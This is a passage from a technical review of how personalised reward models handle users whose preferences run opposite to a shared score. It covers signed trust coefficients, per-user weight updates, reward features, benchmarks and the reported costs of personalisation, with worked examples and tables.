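Descriptions can work much better if the reward model has learned to use them. Pitis and colleagues trained one on about 34,000 comparisons, many of them in pairs where a change of context reversed which answer was better. They had GPT-4 Turbo choose between answers on behalf of five invented users. Without a description, the reward model agreed with two of these users only 31% and 37% of the time, over at least 1,000 comparisons, so it predicted both backwards. With the descriptions, it agreed with them 82% and 80% of the time.

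This clearly corrects a reversal, but under favourable conditions. GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the training data and made the choices, and its choices followed directly from the descriptions. Real people may often want things that their descriptions don't predict.

Ordinary reward models also did better with context, especially specific context. UltraRM, one of the seven models that Elle tested, chose correctly 88% of the time when given a sentence stating what mattered in the answer, 77% with a description of the user's situation, and 75% with a general user profile. Without context, it was near chance on the first two tasks.

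Yet an explicit instruction to reverse its preferences had little effect on UltraRM. On ordinary conversations, it agreed with people's choices 77% of the time. When the prompt asked for bad answers and told it to score poor ones higher, the rate fell only to 72%, not to the roughly 23% that a full reversal would produce. A developer therefore can't rely on correcting a reversal by telling the reward model about it.

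Translating a description of a user into criteria may be more reliable than giving the description directly to a reward model. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that adding a user's past questions to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. They then trained a language model to infer from those questions a list of what the user would want in the current answer, and gave the reward models that list instead. Accuracy recovered and often exceeded its level without any user information.

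The description must also still be true when the user asks the next question. Harry and colleagues had three posts from each of 1,667 people, and only 5.3% of these people fell into the same psychological type all three times. The researchers attribute this mainly to changes in context. But sorting the posts at random into six equally large types would have given 2.8%, so many of the labels may be unreliable. Either way, a developer who labelled someone "distressed" from one post would often be wrong about them in the next conversation.

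### Why the direction depends on the model

The models' scores probably shifted in opposite directions because ordinary training does not teach them how a user profile should affect a score. Ma and colleagues note that general reward models learn from prompts and answers without such profiles. Two models can therefore make similar predictions for ordinary prompts but react differently to a profile that mentions anxiety. One may associate anxiety with conversations in which gentle answers were preferred, and another with conversations in which general advice was not enough. Harry and colleagues did not test these explanations, and the profile's format may matter more than anything it says about the user.

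Unlike a reversal caused by pooling, this kind of error need not follow the majority's preferences and can depend on which reward model the developer chose. For the psychological profiles, the evidence for this covers only the level of the scores. To find out whether the profiles also change which answer a model scores higher, researchers would need to score pairs of answers with and without each profile, using several reward models, and ask people who fit the profile to choose between the same answers. If two models give different answers the higher score for the same person, that person's own choice would show which model is wrong.

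## Learning whether to trust, ignore or reverse each person's choices

A developer can also learn how someone relates to the shared score from their choices, without a description of them. But the score also comes from people's choices, so the developer has to use the same data to work out both what the group wants and who disagrees with it.

Hosseini and colleagues developed TriTrust-PBRL, a method that estimates both together. PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning, in which people compare short recordings of a simulated robot's movements and the robot learns to move in ways that score highly. The same formulas apply when people compare two written answers.

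### How the coefficients change

The method trains one reward model for everyone and gives each rater a signed trust coefficient, the number that multiplies the score gap when the model predicts that rater's choices. For each comparison, training adds this amount to the rater's coefficient:

step size × (choice − predicted probability of A) × (r(A) − r(B))

Here "choice" is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if they chose B. The last two factors are the negative gradient of the training penalty, so each step moves the coefficient in the direction that reduces the penalty. The coefficient rises when the rater picks the higher-scored answer and falls when they pick the lower-scored one. It changes most when the choice was unexpected and the two scores were far apart.

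The coefficient of someone who consistently opposes the score therefore falls below zero. If someone chooses at random, their coefficient moves towards zero on average and, once there, has an average change of zero. Both results describe average changes with the scores held fixed. In real training, the scores keep changing and individual steps can overshoot.

The same choices also change the scores. Each one adds this amount to the gap between A and B:

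step size × coefficient × (choice − predicted probability of A)

If a rater's coefficient is zero, their choices have no effect on the scores. If it is negative, choosing B raises the score of A relative to B.

Suppose three raters compare the same two answers. Raters 1 and 2 choose A, and rater 3 chooses B. Training starts with equal scores and all three coefficients at 1, and the step size is 1. (Real training uses many pairs and much smaller steps.)

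In the first update, the model predicts a 50% chance that each rater chooses A. Rater 1's and rater 2's choices each raise the gap by 0.5, and rater 3's choice lowers it by 0.5, so the gap goes from 0 to 0.5. The coefficients stay at 1 because the gap was zero when the update began.

In the second update, the gap of 0.5 gives each rater a predicted probability of 62%. The coefficients of raters 1 and 2 rise by (1 − 0.62) × 0.5, or 0.19. Rater 3's coefficient changes by (0 − 0.62) × 0.5, or −0.31, which takes it down to 0.69. Repeating the update with the same three choices gives:

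| Update | Score gap, A minus B | Coefficients of raters 1 and 2 | Coefficient of rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 1.59 | −0.26 |

Until the fourth update, rater 3's choice of B holds the gap down. From then on, it increases the gap, as the other raters' choices of A do.

These formulas don't fix the size of the coefficients, since doubling all of them and halving every score gap leaves the predictions unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues therefore squeeze each coefficient into the range from −1 to 1, then divide it by the largest absolute value among them. They also give raters with small coefficients less weight when updating the scores, so random raters lose influence sooner. In a walking task with two aligned raters, two random ones and one opposed one, the robot's reward levelled off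 at about 550 without this weighting and about 950 with it.

### Why the method needs a reliable majority

Changing the sign of every score and every coefficient leaves the fit the same. After the fourth update, for example, the model gives rater 1 a 90% probability of choosing A because the coefficient times the score gap is 1.59 × 1.37, and −1.59 × −1.37 gives the same product. With the signs changed, B is the better answer, raters 1 and 2 are the opposed ones, and only rater 3 judges correctly.

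Collecting more comparisons can't show which version is correct, because both predict every choice equally well. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if the raters' comparisons overlap enough, this is the only ambiguity that matters once the scale is fixed. A robot trained on the reversed scores would learn the opposite of what the developer intended.

In practice, the starting point determines the direction. When all scores start equal and all coefficients start the same, the first update amounts to a majority vote, as in the example. Later updates strengthen the winning side. If two of the three raters had been opposed, the same arithmetic would have given the one aligned rater a negative coefficient.

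A bad starting point can override the majority. If training begins with large random scores, the first coefficient updates favour whichever raters agree with those scores. Hosseini and colleagues compared both starting points with four simulated raters, each of whom judged 256 pairs. The table gives the share of 200 runs that ended with the scores pointing in the right direction, which they defined as a correlation above 0.5 with the true reward.

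| Raters | Scores start at zero | Large random starting scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 aligned, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 aligned, 1 opposed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 aligned, 3 opposed | 0% | 62.5% |

They then tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten aligned, random and opposed raters. Starting from zero, the method learned the right direction in about 99% of runs when aligned raters outnumbered opposed ones. Its accuracy was close to chance when the two groups were equal, and it usually learned the wrong direction when opposed raters outnumbered aligned ones. Random raters made little difference except near a tie, so a "reliable majority" only requires more aligned raters than opposed ones, even if the aligned raters are a minority of the whole group.

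### Robots trained by simulated raters

The researchers also used the method to train robots on four tasks: making a cheetah-like figure run, making another figure walk, opening a door with a robot arm, and sweeping an object into place with a robot arm. They compared it with PEBBLE, which counts every rater equally, and with RIME and MCP, which are designed to cope with individual bad comparisons.

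With one opposed rater out of four, the arm trained with TriTrust-PBRL succeeded at sweeping about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an arm trained directly on the true reward. RIME succeeded roughly half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and PEBBLE and MCP almost never succeeded. In the running task, TriTrust-PBRL earned a reward of about 800, compared with 570 for the best of the other three. TriTrust-PBRL's advantage was smaller when the fourth rater chose at random, because there was no reversed information to recover.

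An opposed rater can be more useful than a random one. In the walking task, a group of two aligned and three random raters led to a reward of 263 after 500 comparisons. Replacing one random rater with an opposed one raised it to 533. Three of the four such replacements helped when there were few comparisons, but most of the benefit had gone by 3,000 comparisons.

Every rater in these tests was a computer program, and the opposed raters had a coefficient of exactly −1 throughout. The results show that the method can find and use this kind of reversal, but they don't show that real people's choices follow the same pattern.

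The method also works less well for people who are only sometimes opposed. A simulated rater who gave the reversed answer at random half the time ended up with a coefficient near zero, and one who did so a quarter of the time ended up with a slightly positive coefficient. A person whose preferences are reversed on half of all topics would also get a coefficient near zero, even if they were perfectly consistent within each topic, so the method would largely ignore their choices instead of reversing the right ones. Hosseini and colleagues leave coefficients that vary with context to future work.

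### GLAD and Crowd-BT

Researchers first developed signed coefficients to combine labels from paid online workers. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD, which estimates the correct label for each image, the skill of each worker and the difficulty of each image together. Its formula is:

P(label is correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the worker's skill, and β is a positive number that is larger for easier images. If β is 1, a worker with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time and a worker with a skill of −2 is right 12% of the time. The second worker's labels are as informative as the first's, because they would be right 88% of the time if reversed.

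GLAD settles the direction by starting with the assumption that most workers have positive skill. The researchers modeled each worker's skill with a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation were both 1, which gives each worker about a 16% chance of having negative skill. A developer can also supply the correct labels for some images. On 160 photographs of smiles, GLAD matched expert labels 78.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for a majority vote. Adding simulated workers who tended to give the wrong label sharply reduced the accuracy of majority voting but barely affected GLAD.

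Crowd-BT applies a similar idea to comparisons. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, give rater k a probability q_k of agreeing with the true preference:

P_k(A over B) = q_k × sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q_k) × sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

A value of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, 0.5 means the rater's choices carry no information, and 0 means they are fully reversed. Hosseini and colleagues tried this formula in place of signed coefficients in the walking task. The robot learned more slowly and levelled off at a reward of about 850 instead of 950, then became unstable.

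Crowd-BT has the same ambiguity about direction. In one simulation by Chen and colleagues, 100 raters made 4,000 comparisons among 100 objects. On average, the raters had a 33% chance of agreeing with the true preference. When training began by assuming that every rater was reliable, Crowd-BT ordered just 11% of pairs correctly, nearly reversing the true ranking. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training ordered 17% correctly.

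Testing each rater on five pairs with known answers and using the results as starting values raised Crowd-BT's accuracy to 90%. Although five answers provide little information about any one rater, the 500 answers from all 100 raters are more than enough to determine a direction that everyone shares.

### Small gains with real raters

These methods have helped less with real people's comparisons. Chen and colleagues had 624 people judge which of two passages was harder to read. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

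In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer way of fitting the signed coefficient. In their larger dataset, 4,091 people made about 250,000 comparisons, judging which of two faces was older. The signed method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for the ordinary model. The difference became large only when the researchers added simulated raters who chose at random or gave reversed answers.

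The face dataset probably contained few reversed raters, because its creators had removed people who did badly on easy pairs. Judgments of age and reading difficulty also depend less on taste than a choice between two stories does. The small gains are therefore weak evidence of how often people's tastes run opposite to a preference model's predictions.

Having few choices per person is another obstacle. In simulations, Shejole and colleagues divided 25,000 comparisons among 500 to 8,000 raters. All the methods became less accurate as the average fell from 50 comparisons per rater to about three.

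### Mistaken raters and people with different tastes

Most of these researchers treat a negative coefficient as a sign that the rater is wrong. Whitehill and colleagues attribute it to malice or "a consistent misunderstanding". This interpretation makes sense for questions with a correct answer. If someone asked to pick the older face thinks the task is to pick the younger one, reversing their choices shows which face they think is older.

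In *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019), Jin, Xu and colleagues used signed coefficients before Hosseini and colleagues did. For their test, they asked 199 people which of two countries had the larger population. They considered this a better test than ranking films because film rankings depend on personal taste.

Reversing people's choices does not serve them if they simply want something else. In the earlier example, a 70% majority usually choose a detailed answer and a 30% minority usually choose a short one. The pooled model scores the detailed answer 0.49 higher. With coefficients of 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority, that gap grows to 1.39, which predicts both groups' choices exactly.

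The fit is now perfect, but the shared score is further from what the minority wants. Their choices of the short answer were counted in training as evidence for the detailed one, and the gap in favour of the detailed answer has nearly tripled. An assistant trained on this score would have a stronger incentive to write detailed answers for everyone, including people who asked for short ones.

An assistant serving someone in the minority would reverse the score rather than their choices. It would rank answers by a_k × r(answer), so if a_k were −1, the lowest-scored answer would come first. In the earlier best-of-16 example, this would turn the reversed person's loss of 0.53 standard deviations into a gain of 0.53.

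Jin and colleagues point out that giving a rater a negative coefficient yields the same formula for that person's choices as replacing each score s with C − s, where C is any constant. The developer still has to decide whether to correct the choices or the score.

A person's choices alone can't show whether to trust, ignore or reverse them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person's behaviour as the result of a goal and a way of turning goals into actions. Someone who wants detailed answers but always picks the wrong one makes the same choices as someone who wants short answers and always picks the right one. Even a complete record of their behaviour would fit both explanations.

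Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because reversing both a person's goal and the way they pursue it gives an explanation about as simple as the original. The developer therefore has to assume something the data can't show, for example that people using an assistant mostly choose what they like.

Questions with known answers can provide some evidence of whether a person is choosing backwards. If a user who always picks the short answer also picks the wrong answer to simple sums, they may have misread the instructions. If they get the sums right, their choice of short answers is more likely to be a preference. This assumes that they want correct arithmetic, an assumption few developers would object to.

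In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) have several raters judge the same pairs and measure how each rater's choices vary with everyone else's. They use this to calculate a weight for each rater without knowing any correct answers. They treat a group that consistently disagrees with the majority as people who may have a different goal, so a developer could train a separate score for that group.

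Their method still assumes that more than half of the raters share one goal. Unlike TriTrust-PBRL, it also needs people to judge the same pairs. The researchers tested it with simulated raters and present its ability to find minority groups as a proof of concept.

### Why reversing the whole score can fail

Keeping someone's choices but reversing the score is right only if they want the opposite of everything the score rewards. Most preference models reward several qualities at once, and a person may disagree about only one of them.

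Suppose a model scores each answer as 2 × accuracy + length, while a user values it as 2 × accuracy − length. Suppose also that accuracy and length are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score and the user's valuation then have a covariance of 4 − 1 = 3, and each has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. Their correlation is therefore 3/5, or 0.6.

If accuracy and length are also normally distributed, the model agrees with this user on about 70% of pairs. But it is always wrong when two answers are equally accurate, because it picks the longer one and the user prefers the shorter one.

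Reversing the whole score would correct the predicted preference for length but get accuracy wrong. The table shows the average result of picking the best of 16 answers with each of three scores, measured in standard deviations from the assistant's average answer.

| Score used to pick the answer | Accuracy | Length | User's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × accuracy + length (original) | +1.58 | +0.79 | +1.06 |
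| −2 × accuracy − length (fully reversed) | −1.58 | −0.79 | −1.06 |
| 2 × accuracy − length (length reversed) | +1.58 | −0.79 | +1.77 |

Fully reversing the score selects short, inaccurate answers, which this user likes much less than the long, accurate ones they were getting. Changing only the weight on length keeps the answers accurate and raises the user's valuation from 1.06 to 1.77.

TriTrust-PBRL would classify this user as someone to trust, because a partial reversal like this one leaves their coefficient positive.

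Even a negative coefficient doesn't justify reversing everything. Suppose the model instead scores accuracy + 2 × length, and the user values accuracy − 2 × length. The correlation is now −0.6, and the model's ranking matches the user's on only about 30% of pairs. Picking the best of 16 answers by the fully reversed score would raise the user's valuation from −1.06 to +1.06.

But the chosen answers would be 0.79 standard deviations less accurate than average, even though the user puts as much weight on accuracy as the model does. Reversing only the weight on length would keep the answers just as short, make them 0.79 standard deviations more accurate than average, and raise the user's valuation to 1.77. This requires a separate weight for each attribute, which a single coefficient per person can't provide.

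## Whether a user's past choices correct the error

Past choices can correct a reversal only if they move the reward model's predictions in the right direction. The simplest way to use them is in-context learning, where the developer puts a few of the user's earlier comparisons in the prompt and labels the chosen and rejected answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Using Context Is Not Enough* that these labels mostly don't affect a reward model's predictions.

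### Swapping the labels

The researchers trained two small reward models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, to predict a simulated user's choice from four of that user's earlier comparisons. They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels in some of those comparisons, left the text of every answer unchanged, and ran the prediction again. Because some swaps make it unclear what the user would now want, they kept only swaps after which every simulated user who fitted the new labels would choose the other answer.

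The flip rate is the share of initially correct predictions that change after such a swap. It would be 100% for a model that always followed the labels and 0% for one that ignored them. The average was 14%.

Suppose two people judged the same four pairs differently and want opposite answers to the next question. If replacing the first person's history with the second's changes the model's answer only about 14% of the time, then whenever the model is right about the first person, it has about an 86% chance of being wrong about the second. Adding the second person's history to the prompt would therefore leave most backward predictions uncorrected.

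The models made some use of the examples. One dataset has two simulated users, one who always prefers the more helpful answer and one who always prefers the more honest one. Adding the examples raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the training questions from 48% to 97%, but it reached only 53% on new questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before. A model can memorise which examples go with which answers without learning what the user likes.

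Telling the smaller model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. The instruction raised the flip rate from 7% to 9% on the two-user dataset, but lowered it from 21% to 8% on a similar dataset with four users.

### Updating the model for each user

Wang and colleagues propose changing some of the reward model's weights for each user instead of relying on the prompt. Their method, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), works in three steps:

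1. The model reads each of the user's past answers and records its internal representation, a long list of numbers, at the end of the answer.
2. It adjusts a small set of weights so that representations like those of the chosen answers raise the score, and representations like those of the rejected answers lower it.
3. It scores the new answers with the adjusted weights, without the history in the prompt.

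In the simplified one-layer version that the researchers analyse, the history changes a new answer's score by:

c × the sum over past pairs of (similarity to the chosen answer − similarity to the rejected answer)

Here c is a positive number, and similarity is the dot product of two representations. Swapping every label changes the sign of every term, so the history's effect on the gap between two new answers keeps its size but changes sign.

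A user's past choices may change the model's scores without changing its prediction. Suppose the shared model scores A 0.3 above B. If the user's history shifts that gap by −0.8, the model picks B, and with the labels on those past choices swapped, it picks A. If the history shifts the gap by only −0.1, the gap is 0.2 with the original labels and 0.4 with the swapped ones, so the model picks A both times. The history corrects a reversed prediction only if it shifts the gap enough to change its sign.

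P-TTT's average flip rate was 78%. The table gives the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new questions. It includes MRM, a method that fine-tunes a few numbers for each user, for comparison.

| Method | 2 simulated users | 4 simulated users | 120 simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| MRM | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
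| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

The pooled model's 49.9% is an average, so the model may have predicted one of the two users well and the other backwards.

P-TTT is also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the history in the prompt. But it still got 39% of the pairs wrong with 120 users, so responding to the labels is not enough to make a model accurate. The two-user and four-user tests used the same types of user that the model had trained on.

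### Weights on shared attributes

Another approach is to describe each user by how much they like or dislike a set of attributes that all users share. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, score an answer for user k as:

r_k(answer) = w_k1 × f_1(answer) + w_k2 × f_2(answer) + …

Each f measures an attribute, or "reward feature", of the answer. Each w is the user's weight on that attribute, and a negative weight means the user dislikes it.

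A negative weight on one attribute is a partial reversal. Take the earlier user who values accuracy as much as the model does but dislikes length. The model starts with a weight of 2 on accuracy and 1 on length. The user compares two equally accurate answers, one a unit longer than the other, and picks the shorter. Logistic regression updates each weight by the same rule as the signed trust coefficient, but uses the difference in that attribute instead of the score gap. The accuracy weight stays the same because the answers don't differ in accuracy. With a step size of 1, the length weight falls by 0.73, the probability the model gave to the user picking the longer answer. The table shows what happens when the user makes the same choice on similar pairs, and what would have happened with a single signed trust coefficient.

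| Times the user chose the shorter answer | Length weight, either method | Accuracy weight, separate weights | Accuracy weight, single coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.54 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 2.00 | −0.60 |
| 3 | −0.72 | 2.00 | −1.45 |

After two choices, both methods correctly predict that the user prefers shorter answers. The single coefficient now also predicts that they prefer inaccurate answers, although they have never chosen one.

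A user's choices can determine separate weights for attributes such as length and accuracy only if those attributes vary separately across the comparisons. If the longer answer in every pair were also more accurate by the same amount, the choices would determine only the sum of the two weights. A developer who wants to know whether someone dislikes length should include some pairs that differ mainly in length.

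The developer also needs attributes that capture what people disagree about. Barreto and colleagues learned them from choices labelled with each rater's identity. When they instead fitted new weights to the features of an ordinary pooled model, the result was no better than the pooled model. This makes sense, because an attribute that half the raters like and half dislike doesn't help predict the pooled choices, so a model trained on those choices is unlikely to learn it.

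### How few choices are enough

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 attributes, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs. That allows 8,192 different raters. The model learned 32 features of its own without being given the 13 attributes. It correctly predicted about 70% of the choices of 500 new raters after seeing ten other choices from each. Accuracy improved with 30 choices, but additional choices helped only slightly.

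GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance when given the same ten choices in the prompt. Both models are from 2024, and few people choose answers by counting adverbs. Still, the result suggests that the problem Wang and colleagues found is not limited to very small models.

Ten to 30 choices is fewer than the 47 needed to detect even a strong reversal in one person. But the test for a reversal treats each person in isolation, while this model starts with what it has learned about how raters differ. The model can also improve predictions on average without showing that any particular rater is reversed. The simulated raters also never chose by mistake, so real people would probably need to make more choices.

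Better predictions led to better answers in this experiment. The personalised and pooled models each picked from up to 40 candidate answers, and the researchers used the simulated rater's own formula to judge which pick was better. The personalised model won more often, and its lead grew with the number of candidates.

A further test used existing reward models in place of people. Each served in turn as the new user. With 50 of that user's choices to learn from, the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. These reward models had learned from real people's choices, but each represents the average of many people.

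More recent work still often relies on simulated users. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) uses each student's choices between tutors' answers to fit that student's weights on known attributes, but a language model, GPT-6-luna, played the students.

Some evidence suggests that attributes can also describe real people's preferences. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Garbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked AI models separately for 115 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from anonymous models. They found that the overall ranking failed to capture most users' preferences, and they could partly predict the individual rankings from the topics and style of users' conversations.

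People can also explain their choices, which may reveal a weight faster than more comparisons would. Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues tested this in *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks* with reviews from Amazon and the book site Goodreads. With no special training, GPT-5 used a user's past reviews to recommend items about as well as a standard system trained on around a million interactions. When a language model condensed the reviews into lists of characteristics that each user liked or disliked, the lists predicted choices as well as the full text did. A remark such as "too long" directly shows whether a weight is positive or negative, although people may describe their tastes in books more reliably than their tastes in AI answers.

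### Personalized RewardBench

Personalized RewardBench, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, is based on real people's requirements. It contains 2,830 questions on art and entertainment, lifestyle, and society, each from a different person. Each question comes with a list of about five things the person wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that covered the list and one that deliberately avoided it. The first counts as the preferred answer.

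Five annotators checked that the two answers differed mainly in how well they suited the person. On a scale from 1 to 5, the preferred answers averaged about 4.9 for covering the list, and the others about 1.5. But the preferred answers were also slightly more helpful in general, scoring 0.4 to 0.7 points higher.

The highest accuracy was Gemini 3 Flash's 75.9% on lifestyle questions. It scored 75.5% on society and 72.4% on art. Ma and colleagues left each person's history out of the main test, so these figures don't measure how well a model uses it. They attribute the models' above-chance scores to overlap between what individuals wanted and what people generally like. When Gemini received the person's list, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%.

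Style may account for some of the 76%. A simple classifier given only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" in each answer identified the preferred answer up to 65% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that a model can't solve the benchmark using style alone, but many of the reward models scored only between 60% and 70%. The top-scoring model also wrote all the answers, which may have given it an advantage.

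Two models scored below 50% in at least one category. InternLM2-1.8B, a small reward model, got 48.5% on art, and PAL, a personalised reward model, got 48.8% on art and 49.3% on lifestyle. These scores aren't evidence that either model predicts judgments backwards, because the 95% confidence interval for InternLM2-1.8B runs from about 45% to 52% and PAL's scores are even closer to chance. The benchmark also has only one question from each person, so it couldn't show that a model predicts a particular person's judgments backwards.

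Ma and colleagues also tested five kinds of fine-tuned reward model with and without a summary of the person's past questions and posts. The summary improved accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and topic with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. A person's history can therefore make predictions better or worse.

### Better predictions without better answers

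The same study shows that accuracy can be a poor predictor of the quality of the answers a model selects. A small assistant wrote 16 answers to each question, and each of six reward models picked one. An LLM judge then scored the picks against the person's list. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest accuracy of the six on every topic, but its picks had the second-highest average score. The picks of the second most accurate model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork, ranked fifth.

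The differences were larger when Ma and colleagues trained the assistant on the reward models' scores. Training with InternLM2-1.8B raised the assistant's average score from about 0.14 to 0.33, while training with the more accurate 20-billion-parameter version lowered it to 0.08. Six reward models are too few to measure precisely how accuracy relates to the assistant's score, but a developer who chose among them by accuracy could have picked one that made the assistant worse.

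Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied the problem in reward-guided decoding, which applies a reward model while the assistant is still writing. At each step, the assistant considers its likeliest next tokens, which are words or parts of words, and picks the one with the highest value of:

log(probability of the token) + λ × reward

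The number λ sets how much influence the reward has. The researchers measured how often each reward model ranked a person's preferred answer higher, and how often this combined score did. More accurate reward models were not reliably better guides. The rank correlation between the two measures across methods was only 0.08 to 0.31 on a dataset of summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the methods identically.

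On PRISM, whose ratings come from real people, personalisation didn't improve average prediction accuracy. Rezk and colleagues trained reward models on 1,232 raters and adapted them to another 139, who had about 15 comparisons each. The pooled model correctly predicted 64.5% of the new raters' held-out choices, while the seven personalised models predicted between 49.1% and 62.7%.

This average could hide a benefit for people with reversed preferences. If a method lost three points for 95% of people and gained 25 points for the other 5%, its average would fall by 1.6 points. That is close to the gap between the pooled model and the best personalised one. Rezk and colleagues did not report accuracy for each person. A handful of choices per person is also very little to learn from.

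To test the writing itself, the researchers built a dataset of abstracts and the titles their writers had given them. An assistant wrote a new title for each abstract, and the researchers measured how many words it shared with the original. The titles from a 3-billion-parameter assistant scored 45.1 out of 100 for overlap with either a pooled reward model that was 85.0% accurate or a personalised one that was 65.6% accurate. Without any reward model, they scored 44.9.

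Adapting a model to a person can even create a reversal that the pooled model didn't have. On the same dataset, the personalised model VPL ranked the researcher's own title above a similar paper's title only 43.6% of the time, although this figure varied by about four points between runs.

For assistants with at least 3 billion parameters, putting relevant examples of the person's past preferences in the prompt worked better than any of the reward models. With 7 billion parameters, the overlap score was 48.9, compared with 46.0 for the best reward model.

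This does not necessarily contradict the label-swap test, in which reward models largely ignored the labels on such examples, because writing a title in someone's style is a different task from working out what they dislike. All the example titles, including the rejected ones, came from papers on similar topics, so an assistant could learn a lot from them without distinguishing the rejected titles from the others. Rezk and colleagues did not swap the labels to test this. Overlap with the original title also measures how closely the assistant imitates a person, and a close imitation may not be what that person would like to read.

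A reward model's scores are a poor measure of the quality of answers that the same model guided. The pooled reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although the two sets differed by only 0.3 points in overlap. For someone whose preferences the model has backwards, a test like this would show near-perfect success while the answers got worse.

### When people judge the personalised answers

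In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) used language models to extract facts and preferences about 47 users from their real conversations with chatbots. Human annotators marked which of these details should affect the answer to a new question. Five language models then wrote answers that used the marked details. Three annotators compared each personalised answer with a generic one from the same model.

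The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as no better than the generic ones. Answers by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly better than generic on average, while those by two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, were slightly worse. When used as judges, all five models rated the personalised answers higher than the annotators did. The best judge's ratings correlated with the annotators' ratings at only about 0.37. Reward models trained on the annotators' ratings did no better, at about 0.3.

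Several open-weight models used as judges gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned something about the user, such as an interest in machine learning, while the annotators barely distinguished between answers that did and didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated such answers 0.39 points lower. Neither kind of judge would suit every user, since some people may like being reminded of what the assistant knows about them and others may find it intrusive.

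The language models also treated too many of the extracted facts as relevant. The annotators considered about 20% of them relevant to a given question, compared with 40% to 60% for the models. One small model treated someone's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question.

Many of the extracted facts were doubtful. For example, a model might infer from a single translation request that someone was learning French. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to flag unsupported facts and had the language model revise them. In a test on 250 facts, this raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%. A wrong fact could give a user a weight with the wrong sign, so this check may prevent personalisation from introducing some reversals.

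The conversations came from real users, but the ratings came from annotators who were judging on behalf of strangers and agreed with one another only moderately. In the earlier memory experiment, people judged answers to their own questions and preferred the personalised one 45.0% of the time. The two studies measured different things, but both suggest that using personal information often fails to improve an answer.

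### Choosing between models for each user

Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, found a larger benefit from selecting among answers that different models had already written. Zervas compared a router, a program that picks which answer to show, with a policy of always showing the answer from the model with the highest average value to users. The router's predicted win rate against that policy was 54% when it used only the prompt and 65% when it also used the person's preferences. Adding the preferences therefore accounted for 11 of the 15 points above an even split.

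The personalised router achieved this while choosing models with lower average benchmark scores. Putting the user's preferences in the baseline model's prompt worked about as well as the router, and combining the two worked better still. The router was less effective when it picked a model before that model had written its answer, because it then had to predict each model's answer.

These win rates come from estimated preferences, which Zervas also used to evaluate the routers. If the estimate for one user had the wrong sign, the router would pick answers that this person disliked, and those answers would count as wins in the evaluation. Routing can also help users whose tastes aren't opposite. Two people may both like accuracy and brevity, yet prefer different answers because one cares more about accuracy.

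The result conflicts less than it seems to with the annotators' lukewarm ratings, because a router can give a short answer to someone who likes short answers without mentioning anything about them, whereas the models that Zhang and colleagues tested had to work facts about the user into their answers.

### Costs of personalisation

Fitting a model to one person's choices can make its answers less safe or less accurate in ways the person never intended. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) reports declines of up to 20% on tests of safety and reasoning after personalisation. These declines can accompany a gain in agreement with the user, so a test that measures only agreement would miss them.

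Personalisation may also affect how readily an assistant goes along with a user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine frontier models on advice, moral judgments and debates. Personalisation made the models more emotionally aligned with users, but its effect on the models' independence of judgment depended on their role.

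Separate weights make some of these drawbacks easier to control. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can add features for agreed measures such as safety and factual accuracy. A developer could keep those features' weights the same for everyone and let a user's choices change only the weights on matters of taste, such as length.

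## What an assistant should do for a user it predicts backwards

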